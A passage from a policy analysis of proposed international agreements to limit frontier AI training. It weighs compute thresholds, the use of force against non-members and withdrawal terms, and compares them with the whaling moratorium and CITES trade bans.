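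The technical body's director could respond by lowering the training limits immediately, for up to 30 days without the Council's approval. The lower limits would bind only members, so the coalition would have to rely on persuasion, sanctions or force to deal with an outsider that had a better algorithm.

### Whether members could lawfully use force

The draft bases its Protective Actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, and claims that this right may require pre-emptive action. This is doubtful because Article 51 preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Some governments and lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but the danger from a training run may be years away, and the country responsible may not intend to harm anyone.

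The draft makes this harder to justify by presuming that any unauthorised run above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. That presumption would cover a non-member that trained a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than DeepSeek-V3 took. Members would still have to show that force was necessary and proportionate, and bombing a data centre over a model of that size would presumably fail that test. But the presumption would make it easier for a country to claim self-defence when it had other motives.

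Members would promise not to treat one another's Protective Actions as provocations. A non-member country targeted by such an action would have made no such promise, and under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot impose duties on a country without its consent. A Security Council resolution would provide a much firmer legal basis, but even if the United States and China supported it, any of the other permanent members (Britain, France and Russia) could veto it.

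Scher and colleagues cite the cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that countries have used force against dangerous technology, but not that international law allows it. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor, although Israel had claimed self-defence.

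Even lawful threats might not make the world safer. Scher and colleagues argue that a clear threat deters, and that stating the conditions for using force makes abuse less likely. A country is also less likely to race if it expects to lose its data centres before it finishes. But a government that fears an air strike has reason to hide its chips, and one that thinks it is close to success may speed up. Bombing a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of war the treaty is meant to prevent. MIRI itself warns that partial adoption could lead to increasingly "invasive and destabilizing countermeasures".

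MIRI wants membership to be at least as wide as that of the NPT, which has about 190 members. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and did the same. The world has so far survived these four exceptions. Scher and colleagues think even one superintelligence built outside the agreement would be comparable to a mass nuclear exchange, so a treaty with the NPT's record would fail by their standard. This is their best argument for harsh measures against outsiders, but it also suggests how hard it would be for those measures to succeed every time.

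### Higher limits need fewer members

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give a figure for the largest permitted training run. The table includes two that the earlier sections did not discuss: *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The column on clusters converts their limits on processing speed into an equivalent number of H100s.

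| Proposal | Forbidden above | Needs approval or a licence above | Largest cluster without monitoring or a licence | Export controls on AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s | Yes |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure | Yes |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 100 H100s | No |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 1,000 H100s | No |

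The compute limit affects how many countries must join. At the rental prices used earlier, a training run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $1.4 billion, so an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the developers that could afford one. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million, which companies and universities in dozens of countries could afford. An agreement with a high limit therefore needs fewer members, but it also permits more powerful models.

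This advantage would not last. If the compute requirement keeps falling threefold a year, in a little over six years 10^24 FLOP will produce what 10^27 does now. By then, an agreement that began with two countries would need almost as many members as Scher and colleagues' draft needs today. The founders could use those years to recruit more countries, but they would have to offer those countries something in return for joining.

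Only three of the eight proposals include export controls on AI chips, and only the MIRI draft also covers ordinary advanced chips and possible limits on outsiders' access to cloud computing. Most of the others focus more on verifying that members comply.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would require developers above a compute threshold to undergo audits of their models, security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Countries might find this treaty easier to join than one that began with a ban, since they would give up nothing until an audit went badly. But it relies on tests to detect danger in time, and Scholefield and colleagues accept that such tests cannot establish that a model is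 safe.

Membership would also depend on who can audit the models. An auditing institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, the United States, Britain, Japan and several others had such institutes. China had no official one, though five Chinese institutions together did similar work. Countries without an institute could share a regional one.

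Their review also describes a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which an international body would certify that countries meet safety standards. To stay certified, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Outsiders would therefore lose customers without the coalition having to decide on sanctions each time.

Other researchers doubt that any treaty is feasible soon. The United States, China and the EU are competitors with different approaches to regulation, and negotiating and ratifying a treaty is slow. They would rather build up the existing summits, standards bodies and voluntary declarations, with different countries joining different parts. This could bring in countries that would never accept foreign inspectors, but it would leave any of them free to continue frontier training.

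### Leaving when an outsider catches up

Members also need to know what they may do if a non-member is about to overtake them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a treaty signed by China and the members of NATO. The treaty caps training compute, and some countries outside it have much less ability to develop frontier AI than the members, but enough to matter. Finke expects that in practice every country capable of hosting frontier development would probably sign, but tests whether the agreement would survive if some did not.

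This membership would include the Netherlands, where ASML is based, but not Taiwan, home to TSMC, or South Korea, home to SK Hynix and Samsung. Without those two countries' cooperation, the signatories would have little control over where new chips went, and Finke does not assume that they could keep the chips from outsiders.

Finke recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out when it was safe to raise the cap. If the signatories could not agree on the organisation's conditions by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. A signatory could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose this period by imagining an outsider that had just acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and was starting to build a data centre. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months,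 so a signatory that gave notice at once could resume training at about the time the outsider's data centre was ready.

The MIRI draft requires three times as much notice and makes the departing country give up its chips. Finke's exit clause lets signatories resume training to stay ahead of an outsider, while Scher and colleagues want signatories to stop the outsider. Staying ahead protects the signatories if the danger is that a rival will gain power over them, but a second project only adds to the danger if any superintelligence would be uncontrollable.

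A short notice period also makes the treaty more fragile, because one outsider's progress could give every signatory grounds to leave. Similarly, the United States cited threats from outsiders when it withdrew in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against each other's missiles. President George W. Bush said that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks", but the treaty had never bound those groups and countries.

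Countries may refuse to join a treaty that they cannot leave. Finke's treaty has no means of shutting down a signatory's chips, so it depends mainly on signatories' concern for their reputations. A signatory that felt trapped might break it. Finke would drop the treaty's right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

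## The whaling moratorium: members, objectors and non-members

The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling of 1946 is easy to leave. A government can withdraw with about six months' notice and keep its ships. It can also remain a member and exempt itself from a new rule by objecting in time. Yet the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which runs the convention, has kept a ban on commercial whaling for 40 years, and catches are far below their old level.

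### How the limit went to zero

The catch limits are in an annex to the convention called the Schedule, which members can amend by a three-quarters majority. An amendment takes effect after 90 days unless a government objects. If one does, the others get more time to decide whether to object too, and the amendment then binds only the governments that have not objected. Members objected routinely. IWC's *Amendments To The Schedule Of The International Convention* records that Brazil, Japan and the Soviet Union objected to Southern Hemisphere limits for 1984/85.

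The Commission began with narrower bans. In 1979 it stopped factory ships from taking any whales except minkes, a small and fairly abundant species (Marine Mammal Commission). In 1982 it added paragraph 10(e) to the Schedule, which set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season for fleets at sea and from 1986 for coastal whalers. The paragraph called for a review by 1990, so the ban began as a pause. But a new catch limit needs another three-quarters majority, and nobody has assembled one. The latest attempt to reopen commercial whaling, led by Antigua and Barbuda, ended in October 2026 when Grenada withdrew the resolution (Alberts, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*).

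Any country can join the Commission by adhering to the convention, whether or not it hunts whales (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024*, 2024). Opponents of whaling reached their majority in 1982 partly by recruiting countries that had no whalers. Whaling countries could exempt themselves from the moratorium by objecting, and IWC's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* lists four that did: Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union. Paragraph 10(e) bound all other members from February 1983, and Peru withdrew its objection that July. The other three, which were not legally bound, killed 6,176 whales in the first seasons of the moratorium, about 92% of the recorded world catch.

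### The *Sierra* and its customers

Countries that had never joined the International Whaling Commission did not need to object, because the moratorium did not bind them. In the 1970s, some of these countries had whaling industries, and others provided flags of convenience, which let foreign owners register ships where regulation is light.

The best-known of these ships was the *Sierra*, a former Dutch whale catcher. The Japanese fishing company Taiyo entered the business with Norwegian partners in 1968, according to the campaign group Earth Island Institute. The *Sierra* had a large freezer and a stern ramp, so one small vessel could catch whales, cut them up and store the meat. It hunted in the Atlantic for about a dozen years under flags including those of the Bahamas, Somalia and Cyprus. Earth Island Institute says the ship caught thousands of whales, including protected blue, humpback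 and right whales. Earthtrust, another campaign group, names three sister ships that also worked for Japanese firms.

The exact number of whales is hard to check, because a ship outside the Commission had no duty to report its catch. But the newspaper article *Mystery of sunken whaler*, published in 1980, also identifies Japan as the market for the *Sierra*'s meat. Japan was a member of the Commission. Its companies could therefore buy meat from whales that their own fleets were not allowed to kill.

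### Closing the market

The ship's owners could not replace their main customer, Japan, as easily as they could change the ship's flag. At the end of June 1979, Japan decided to ban imports of whale products from countries outside the Commission. The other members adopted a similar resolution in July. The Commission also asked members not to transfer whaling ships or equipment to non-members. Its resolutions are only recommendations, so Japan's ban mattered most.

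Japan's ban on importing whale products from non-members gave whaling countries a reason to join the International Whaling Commission. Chile, Peru, South Korea and Spain joined around that time. They could still object to individual limits, as Peru did, but they now had to report their catches and defend them to other members.

It is less clear what stopped the *Sierra*, because a magazine exposé, the Japanese ban and a ramming by activists all came within two months. Paul Watson and two companions rammed the ship off Portugal on 16 July 1979. Animal People's *Paul and the pirate* (1997) reports that other activists later sank the *Sierra* and three more whalers, and that the remaining pirate ships left the Atlantic. The owners claimed they had already decided not to send the *Sierra* to sea again, and pointed out that they had renewed its insurance only for damage in port. Their representative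 mentioned both bad publicity and the Japanese ban.

### American threats

The United States could pressure members and non-members alike. According to the 1986 Supreme Court opinion published by FindLaw, the Pelly Amendment of 1971 requires the Secretary of Commerce to tell the president if a country's nationals "diminish the effectiveness" of an international fishery conservation programme. After this step, called certification, the president may ban fish imports from that country.

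The United States could certify a country that had broken no rule binding on it. For the 1973/74 season, the Commission set a limit of 5,000 minke whales. Japan and the Soviet Union objected and took 7,713 between them. They reportedly thought it more profitable to hunt the whales to extinction and convert the ships than to keep the fleets running on small catches. According to Environmental Law Reporter (2011), the United States certified both countries, but the president imposed no sanctions.

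Congress responded in 1979 with the Packwood-MagnusonAmendment, which removed the president's discretion, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Japan Whaling Association et al v. American Cetacean Society et al*. Once the Secretary certified a country for undermining the whaling convention, the government had to cut that country's fishing allocation in American waters by at least half. This fishing was worth much more to Japan than whaling.

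In 1984 Japan promised to end commercial whaling, and in return the United States agreed not to certify it, although Japan was still exceeding the Commission's limits. Conservation groups sued to force a certification, but the Supreme Court ruled narrowly in 1986 that the Secretary could choose not to certify. Japan withdrew its objection in stages between May 1987 and April 1988. The 1984 exchange of promises is the best evidence that the American threat worked.

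The evidence from the Soviet Union is weaker. The United States certified it in 1985 and halved its fishing allocation, but the Soviet fleet hunted in the Antarctic for two more seasons before stopping. Norway also stopped commercial whaling after 1987 and resumed in 1993. According to Statista, it stopped under threat of sanctions.

By then the United States had less leverage, because American boats had taken over most of the fishing in American waters and there was little foreign access left to cut. It could still ban imports, and *Norwegian Whaling and the Pelly Amendment* (Hawes, 2015) describes the government threatening Norway with a ban. But according to Humane Society International, the United States has never imposed trade sanctions over whaling. Iceland seems to have discounted the threat. The government page *Pelly Amendment* records that the United States certified Iceland in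 February 2014 over its trade in whale meat. Iceland caught 137 fin whales that year and 155 the next, up from 134 in 2013.

### Catches since the moratorium began

The table adds up the figures in the IWC's *Total catches*. It leaves out illegal catches by members, which never exceeded 22 whales a year. After the first row, each Antarctic season counts towards the year in which it began.

| Year | Members, commercial | Members, research permits | Members, aboriginal hunts | Non-members |
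|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985/86 and 1986 | 6,176 | 185 | 357 | 9 |
| 1990 | 0 | 332 | 321 | 12 |
| 2000 | 487 | 532 | 328 | 11 |
| 2010 | 676 | 445 | 408 | 26 |
| 2018 | 606 | 640 | 307 | 18 |
| 2022 | 729 | 0 | 365 | 291 |

Between the table's first row and 1990, members' commercial catch fell by 6,176 whales while non-members' catch rose by three, so the leakage rate to non-members was close to zero. More whaling shifted to research permits within the Commission, under which the catch grew by 147 whales, or about 2% of the reduction. The jump in non-members' catch by 2022 came from Japan, which had left the Commission in 2019.

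The figures for non-members are the least reliable. Most of the whales in that column before 2019 are sperm whales that Indonesian villagers caught by traditional methods, and the numbers are unofficial. An earlier edition, IWC's *Total catches since 1986*, lists zero for Indonesia in every year from 1988 to 2009 because the IWC had no information. Catches by a ship like the *Sierra* would not appear in either version unless somebody reported them.

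*Commercial Whaling*, by the charity Marine Connection, gives more recent figures. Norway caught 418 minke whales and Iceland 85 fin whales in 2026, and Japan caught 293 whales of four species in 2025. These catches total about 800 whales, equal to 13% of the commercial catch in the moratorium's first seasons. Japan, the only non-member among the three, took more than a third of them.

### Four ways out

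Norway, Iceland, Japan and Canada each found a different way to hunt whales without the Commission's approval.

Norway has relied on its 1982 objection to continue whaling. It remains a full member of the IWC, votes on other countries' catch limits and sets its own. The IWC called on Norway to stop in 1995, 1996 and 1997, and complained in a 1998 resolution that Norway had raised its quota again. Only governments that act early can use objections, since a member that accepted the moratorium in 1982 cannot object to it now.

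Iceland had accepted the moratorium. It hunted under research permits until 1989, left the Commission in 1992, and returned in 2002 with a reservation, a condition that a country attaches when it joins a treaty. The reservation gave Iceland the exemption from paragraph 10(e) that it had failed to claim twenty years before. According to the IWC's *2002 Special Meeting* (2002), Iceland's status dominated the opening of two annual meetings and then of a special meeting in Cambridge, where members narrowly accepted its return. Treaty records kept by the Dutch government show that Mexico still declared it would not regard Iceland as a party to the convention. If every member could leave and rejoin with a reservation, the 90-day deadline for objections would have little effect.

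Japan used the convention's exemption for science, which lets a member issue permits to kill whales for research and set the number itself. Japan killed 273 minke whales in the first season, 1987/88, just after it stopped commercial whaling in the Antarctic. By 2019 it had killed about 17,600 whales under such permits and sold most of the meat. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for the purposes of scientific research. Japan skipped one Antarctic season, redesigned the programme and resumed whaling there.

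Japan finally announced its withdrawal in December 2018 and left on 30 June 2019. Its catch then fell, from 640 whales killed under research permits in 2018 to 270 killed commercially in 2022, because it had given up hunting in the Antarctic and now hunts only in its own waters. Only members can use the convention's research exemption, so Japan lost its legal justification for whaling in the Antarctic when it left. It still attends meetings as an observer and reports its whaling there, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

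Canada left the Commission in 1982, saying it no longer had any direct interest in whaling, according to NOAA (1996), the American fisheries agency. Its Inuit communities have since killed between zero and four bowhead whales a year. The Commission allows very similar hunts in Alaska, but Canada does not ask for its permission. After the Inuit killed two bowheads in 1996, the United States certified Canada under the Pelly Amendment. The law thus applied broadly to non-members, though killing two whales did far less harm than the hundreds of kills Japan was making each year as a member.

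### Which whales, and whose hunts

The convention does not define "whale", but the governments that negotiated it attached a list of names covering the large species. Some members treat that list as the limit of the Commission's authority, while others think the Commission may regulate all cetaceans, including dolphins and porpoises. In practice, the Commission studies the smaller species and gives advice, but the moratorium does not protect them.

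Greenpeace estimates that hunters deliberately kill more than 100,000 dolphins and small whales a year, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*. That is about seventy times the number of large whales killed in 2022, though each animal yields much less meat. Switzerland proposed a resolution to protect small cetaceans at the 2026 meeting, but withdrew it before a working group could discuss it. The conservation group Pro Wildlife believes the resolution would have passed easily.

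Small cetaceans are also the most likely substitute for the whales that the moratorium protects. Japan's hunt for Dall's porpoises grew sharply in the late 1980s, as whale meat became scarce. Poor earlier records make it hard to calculate how much hunting moved from the protected whales to small cetaceans. In 1981 the Commission's specialists complained that members' figures for small cetaceans were "in large part incomplete", in a passage that Statistics Norway reprinted.

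Japanese critics argued that the moratorium covered too much. Minke whales were the only species commercial fleets still hunted in the Antarctic, and *The "Whale War" Between Japan and U.S* describes them as far from any danger of extinction. Separate catch limits for each stock would have let this hunt continue, but members would have had to agree on the size of each stock. Catches would also have been much harder to check against many limits than against a single limit of zero.

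The Commission also exempts aboriginal subsistence whaling, which it allows in Alaska, Greenland, the Russian region of Chukotka, and St Vincent and the Grenadines. The catch has hardly changed, at 357 whales in 1986 and 365 in 2022. The exemption depends on who is hunting and why, so it covers Greenlanders who hunt minke whales but not Japanese villagers who hunt the same species. Japan spent some thirty years asking for an allowance for its coastal whaling towns, but the Commission refused because the towns hunted commercially.

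These exemptions need a three-quarters majority too, which gives the whaling countries and their allies some bargaining power. In 2002 the annual meeting failed to agree on new limits for bowhead whales, and members had to hold the special meeting in Cambridge to reconsider them.

### Why no new whaling countries appeared

The IWC's records show no country starting commercial whaling for the first time after 1986. The moratorium cannot fully explain this, because it binds only members that accepted it. A country that had never joined could have started without breaking the convention.

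Two countries that were free of the moratorium also chose not to hunt commercially. Russia inherited the Soviet objection and has never withdrawn it, so it is exempt, like Norway, but the Soviet fleet made its last commercial catch in 1987. Iceland was outside the Commission from 1992 to 2002 and caught no whales in those years. A likely reason is that Japan, the obvious customer for Icelandic whale meat, could not import it from a non-member.

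American pressure may also have discouraged newcomers. Norway, with an established industry, was willing to risk a ban on its fish exports, but a country with no whalers had less reason to take that risk. *International Mismanagement of Whales* (1991) argues that economic force and sabotage partly made up for the Commission's failures. Norway resumed whaling in 1993 despite both.

Demand for whale meat has also collapsed. Japan consumed about 200,000 tons a year in the 1960s and consumes roughly 5,000 now, according to WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026). Part of the fall must come from the restrictions, which reduced supply. But whalers now leave much of their legal quota unused. Norwegian whalers caught a quarter of their quota in 2026 and sell some of the meat for pet food. Icelandic whalers caught a little over half of theirs, after staying in port in 2024 and 2025 partly because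 demand was weak, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (2026).

Weak demand explains recent decades better than the late 1980s, when companies had only recently been paying for pirate catches. At that time V, the prize in the earlier entry condition p × V > C, was small mainly because outsiders could not sell to Japan. Whaling had also reduced many populations by up to 90%, which made whales more expensive to find. CITES, the wildlife trade treaty, also protects whales from commercial trade, though Japan, Norway and Iceland have exempted themselves. The Japanese market later shrank, so an outsider would have gained little even if Japan had lifted its import ban. The moratorium has therefore never had to stop a new country with a strong commercial reason to start whaling.

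## CITES: a trade ban that works by listing species

Japan's ban on whale meat from non-members put pressure on those countries because they needed Japanese customers. The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora (CITES) applies similar pressure to protect thousands of species. It controls what crosses a border but doesn't forbid anyone to kill an elephant or fell a tree. Its members must turn away listed wildlife that arrives without the right papers, even from a country that never joined.

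The convention took effect in 1975. It now has 185 parties and covers more than 40,900 species, about five-sixths of them plants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (2026). With so many members, few countries remain outside for the trade to move to, but it can still shift to unlisted species.

### The three appendices

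CITES sorts species into three appendices. The table follows the treaty text in the Centre for International Law's *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (1973).

| Appendix | Species | Who lists them | Main papers required |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Threatened with extinction and affected by trade | Two-thirds of the parties voting | Export permit and import permit |
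| II | At risk if trade is uncontrolled, or hard to control separately from such species | Two-thirds of the parties voting | Export permit |
| III | Protected by one country that wants help from others | That country alone | Export permit from that country, certificate of origin from others |

Before a country exports an Appendix I or II species, its scientific authority must advise that the export will not harm the species' survival. For Appendix I, the exporting country must also check that an import permit exists, and the importing country must be satisfied that the buyer's purpose is not primarily commercial. This last requirement makes Appendix I a ban on commercial trade. Appendix II holds about 97% of listed species, so CITES regulates trade in most of them without banning it.

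The rules also cover animals caught on the high seas and landed in a member country, but not sales within a country. At the conference of the parties in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, in late 2025, Burkina Faso and three other African countries wanted more pressure on governments to close their domestic ivory markets. Japan, Namibia and others replied that CITES has no mandate over domestic markets, and the committee did not agree to the proposal (Harris, Botchwey and colleagues, 2025, *CITES CoP20 Highlights*).

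### How a species gets onto the list

Any party can propose a species for Appendix I or II, but it must submit the proposal at least 150 days before the conference, which meets roughly every three years. Adoption requires a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions. A listing takes effect 90 days after the meeting unless the parties agree on a delay, according to the US Fish and Wildlife Service's *CITES CoP20 Amendments to Appendices I and II* (2026). The Samarkand meeting ended on 5 December 2025, so most of its changes took effect on 5 March 2026.

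If demand for a species surges just after a conference, the species may therefore go without protection for more than three years. The parties can vote by post between meetings, but if any party objects to a proposal, at least half of the parties must vote. Appendix III is quicker because a country can list a species at any time without a vote. A pause agreement that lists AI developers by name would likewise leave a new developer uncovered until it was added to the list.

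### What non-members have to do

Under Article X of the convention, a member may trade with a country that has not joined only if that country's authorities issue documents that substantially conform to the convention's permit requirements. A non-member that wants to sell Appendix II orchids to Germany needs officials who can certify that the plants were legally obtained and that exporting them does no harm. It therefore carries much of the administrative burden of membership without getting a vote. If its customers are in member countries, it also cannot avoid the ban on commercial trade in Appendix I species.

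This makes staying outside less attractive, but it depends on honest paperwork, because a customs officer in Hamburg cannot check whether a foreign scientist really counted the orchids. To reduce the risk, a CITES resolution provides for a directory of the authorities that non-members have designated and asks members to report inconsistencies. Members are also supposed to get favourable advice from the CITES secretariat before they import captive-bred animals of Appendix I species from a non-member. Traders have an obvious reason to pass off wild animals as captive-bred, because the convention treats Appendix I animals bred for commercial purposes as if they were in Appendix II.

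### Why a reservation needs a partner

Members can exempt themselves from a listing by making a reservation, either within 90 days of the vote or when they join. For Appendix III species, they can do so at any time. Other members then treat the country as a non-member for trade in that species. The table shows how this affects commercial trade in an Appendix I species taken from the wild.

| Seller | Buyer | Can they trade commercially? |
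|---|---|---|
| Bound by the listing | Bound by the listing | No |
| Bound by the listing | Non-member or reserving member | No, the seller must refuse |
| Non-member or reserving member | Bound by the listing | No, the buyer must refuse |
| Non-member or reserving member | Non-member or reserving member | Yes, as far as CITES is concerned |

A country that objected to the whaling moratorium could keep whaling on its own, but a country that makes a reservation under CITES also needs a trading partner that is exempt. For example, CITES's *Reservations* (2025) lists reservations by Iceland, Japan and Norway on the fin whale, so Iceland can sell fin whale meat to Japan. A country that sells only to its own citizens does not need a reservation, because CITES does not restrict domestic trade.

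In May 2025, 51 countries had at least one reservation. The United Kingdom had the most, with 97, but these all concerned Appendix III species and mostly applied only to some of its territories. Japan's 32, Iceland's 23 and Norway's 11 were all for marine species. The number of reservations is therefore a poor measure of how much trade escapes CITES rules, since one reservation by a large importer may matter more than dozens by a country that hardly trades in the species.

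### Suspending trade with a member

CITES has no enforcement powers of its own. Its Standing Committee, a smaller group of parties that runs the convention between conferences, can recommend that all members stop trading listed species with a country that lacks adequate laws, tolerates smuggling or fails to report. In December 2025 such recommendations affected 35 countries. For ten of them, including Libya, Somalia and Oman, the recommendations covered either all trade in listed species or all commercial trade in them. A member that neglects its duties can therefore face tighter trade restrictions than a non-member that provides adequate documents.

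Some governments have responded quickly. In 2023, CITES recommended that members suspend commercial trade with Mexico because it had failed to stop illegal fishing that endangered the vaquita, a small porpoise. The suspension ended later that year after Mexico showed progress on enforcement. Oman's suspension lasted from February 2024 until 2026, when the country adopted a further legal instrument and its legislation met the requirements, according to CITES (2026).

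These cases are decent evidence that a suspension can get a law passed, since governments acted and the suspensions then ended. They are weaker evidence about the effect on smuggling, because it is much harder to check how many animals still leave Oman illegally than whether it has a new law. A suspension also puts little pressure on a government whose traders have no legal business to lose.

### Ivory and the United Arab Emirates

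The African elephant was in Appendix II from 1977, so exporters with permits could sell ivory. Over the next decade poachers fed large amounts of ivory into this legal trade. By 1988 more than 90% of the ivory traded internationally came from poached elephants, according to an estimate in a campaign group's *Elephant Related Trade Timeline*. African elephant numbers fell by almost half in the decade before 1990, according to the US Fish and Wildlife Service's *CITES & Elephants*.

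A country outside the convention was useful to ivory traders. The United Arab Emirates joined CITES in 1974 but left on 27 January 1988. CITES's *Member countries*, written when the convention had 180 parties, describes this as the only withdrawal so far. Dubai and Sharjah, two of the seven emirates, had ivory warehouses and back-street carving shops. Shops there could carve tusks into beads and figurines without having to ask for CITES papers. Other countries were still supposed to require comparable documents for the carvings, but an officer could hardly tell which tusk a bead came from.

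Accounts differ slightly on how this business ended. The Emirates Natural History Group's newsletter, *Bulletin 41* (1990), dates the closure of the warehouses and shops to 1989. According to the country's report to CITES, Dubai banned the buying, selling and carving of ivory in 1988 and burnt 12 tons of confiscated ivory in 1992.

The Emirates rejoined on 9 May 1990, four months after a worldwide ban on commercial ivory trade began. The ban had made staying outside CITES much less valuable, because members could no longer import ivory commercially. But on either account the clampdown in Dubai came before the ban took effect, so the ban cannot be the whole explanation. Britain had also been pressing the Emirates to tighten their controls.

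Even after the Emirates rejoined, the Standing Committee recommended suspending trade with the country. UN News' *Endangered species treaty prompts environmental reforms in countries* (2002) reports that the committee agreed to lift the suspension in three phases after the government made pledges about birds of prey.

### The ivory ban and the later sales

In October 1989 the parties voted to move the African elephant to Appendix I, and the ban began in January 1990. Several countries made reservations, which left them outside the ban. Sands and Bedecarre describe how conservation groups challenged the reservations publicly and on legal grounds. An exporter with a reservation still needed a buyer outside the ban, and the United States had already stopped commercial imports of African ivory in 1989.

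Zimbabwe, Botswana, Namibia, Malawi and South Africa have generally opposed the ban. In 1997 the parties moved the recovering elephant populations of Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe back to Appendix II, with strict limits on ivory. They could do this because the convention's definition of "species" includes geographically separate populations. Because tusks from Botswana look like tusks from Kenya, the narrower ban was harder to enforce than one covering every elephant.

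The parties also allowed the three countries a one-time sale of 50 tons of stockpiled ivory. In 2002 they approved another sale, by Botswana, Namibia and South Africa, but it could not go ahead until a further agreement in July 2007, according to Current Conservation's *Elephants and the Ivory Trade Ban*.

People disagree about whether such sales reduce or increase poaching. To use invented numbers, suppose people buy 100 tons of illegal ivory a year, a legal sale adds 50 tons, and the price stays constant. If buyers don't care where their ivory comes from, poachers can sell only 50 tons that year. But suppose the legal sale makes ivory respectable and attracts new customers who want another 70 tons a year. Poachers can then sell 120 tons in the year of the sale and 170 tons a year once the legal stock is gone.

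Resources' *Can market incentives from limited, legalized trade in certain products help protect* attributes the first argument to economists and the second to conservationists and legal experts, who add that smugglers can pass off illegal goods as legal ones. Opponents of the ban also argue that if elephants bring in no money, the people who live alongside them have less reason to protect them and more reason to turn their habitat into farms.

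By 2011, after both ivory sales, poachers were killing tens of thousands of African elephants a year. However, changes in incomes and tastes in the buying countries could have increased poaching without the sales. There have been too few sales to average out such influences, and there is no second world market without a sale to use as a comparison. Traders also knew from 2002 that another sale was likely, so they could have reacted years before it happened, which makes it hard to link changes in poaching to the sale date. At Samarkand, the parties rejected proposals to trade in confiscated ivory and rhino horn.

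### From European eels to American ones

Ivory traders had few close substitutes for elephant tusks, but eel farmers could switch among several eel species. Farmers cannot yet breed eels commercially, so they buy wild fry, called glass eels, and raise them in ponds and tanks, mostly in East Asia.

The parties put the European eel in Appendix II in 2007, and the listing took effect in March 2009. The European Union then suspended all exports and imports of the species because its scientists could not verify that trade was harmless. Crook and Nakamura note in *Glass eels* that countries outside the EU could still trade European eels with one another.

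Demand moved to the American eel, which was not listed. Shiraishi and Kaifu (2023), in *Early warning of an upsurge in international trade in the American Eel*, used customs data to show that East Asian imports of live fry from the Americas rose from 2 tons in 2004 to 157 tons in 2022. Almost all the 2022 imports went to Hong Kong, including 100.6 tons from Haiti, 43.4 tons from Canada and 12.7 tons from the United States.

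The new species also reached the shops. In 2024 researchers tested the DNA of 133 broiled eels on sale in Japan, and WWF Japan (2025) reports that about 60% were Japanese eels and 40% American. All 51 eels produced in Japan were Japanese eels, but more than half of the 82 imported from China were American.

Chuo University (2023), where Shiraishi and Kaifu work, says the shift to American eels happened because the European eel was listed and catches of the Japanese eel fell. Farmers would presumably have bought more American fry even if Europe had kept exporting, so the increase of 155 tons does not measure leakage from the listing alone. To calculate a leakage rate, researchers would need to know how much European trade fell because of the listing and how much of the American increase replaced it.

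Customs data overstate the shift to American eels if traders declare European fry as American, and understate it if they smuggle American fry. DNA tests can identify the species even when the label is false, but a single survey of Japanese shops cannot show what was on sale before 2009. Together, the customs data and DNA tests clearly show that Asian farms now use large numbers of American eels, but they don't establish how much of this the listing caused.

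Timber buyers have made similar switches. In 2013 the parties listed Siamese rosewood, which Chinese furniture makers prize, and traders turned to other rosewoods in the same genus, *Dalbergia*.

### Listing the whole group

The convention allows parties to list a species that is not itself in danger if this is necessary to control trade in one that is. This is the basis for look-alike listing. Without it, a smuggler could declare a protected species as an unprotected one that inspectors can't tell apart from it.

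In 2016 the parties put the rest of the *Dalbergia* rosewoods in Appendix II. In 2022 they added the remaining requiem sharks, including the blue shark. Dried fins from this family are hard to identify. All eight species of pangolin have been in Appendix I since 2017, though they were listed because their numbers had declined.

Look-alike listing is meant to stop false labelling, but it also restricts substitution. A buyer who switches from one *Dalbergia* species to another still needs a permit, and the exporting country has to consider whether the second species can withstand the trade. However, furniture makers may accept wood from a different genus if its colour and grain are similar, so even a broad listing can shift demand to unlisted species.

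The fishing industry objects that look-alike rules make it too easy to list a species. An industry statement published by PerishableNews warns that genus-wide listings can increase illegal trade, distort markets and disrupt fisheries management that already works. A country with a healthy, well-run fishery has to pay for permits and scientific advice because its fish resembles one that others have overfished.

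The parties have sometimes listed species against expert advice. At Samarkand they put all smooth-hound sharks in Appendix II, although an expert panel from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) had found that the sharks did not meet the criteria for trade restrictions, according to SeafoodSource's *CITES adds broad protections for sharks, nixes proposals on eels*.

### The eel vote in Samarkand

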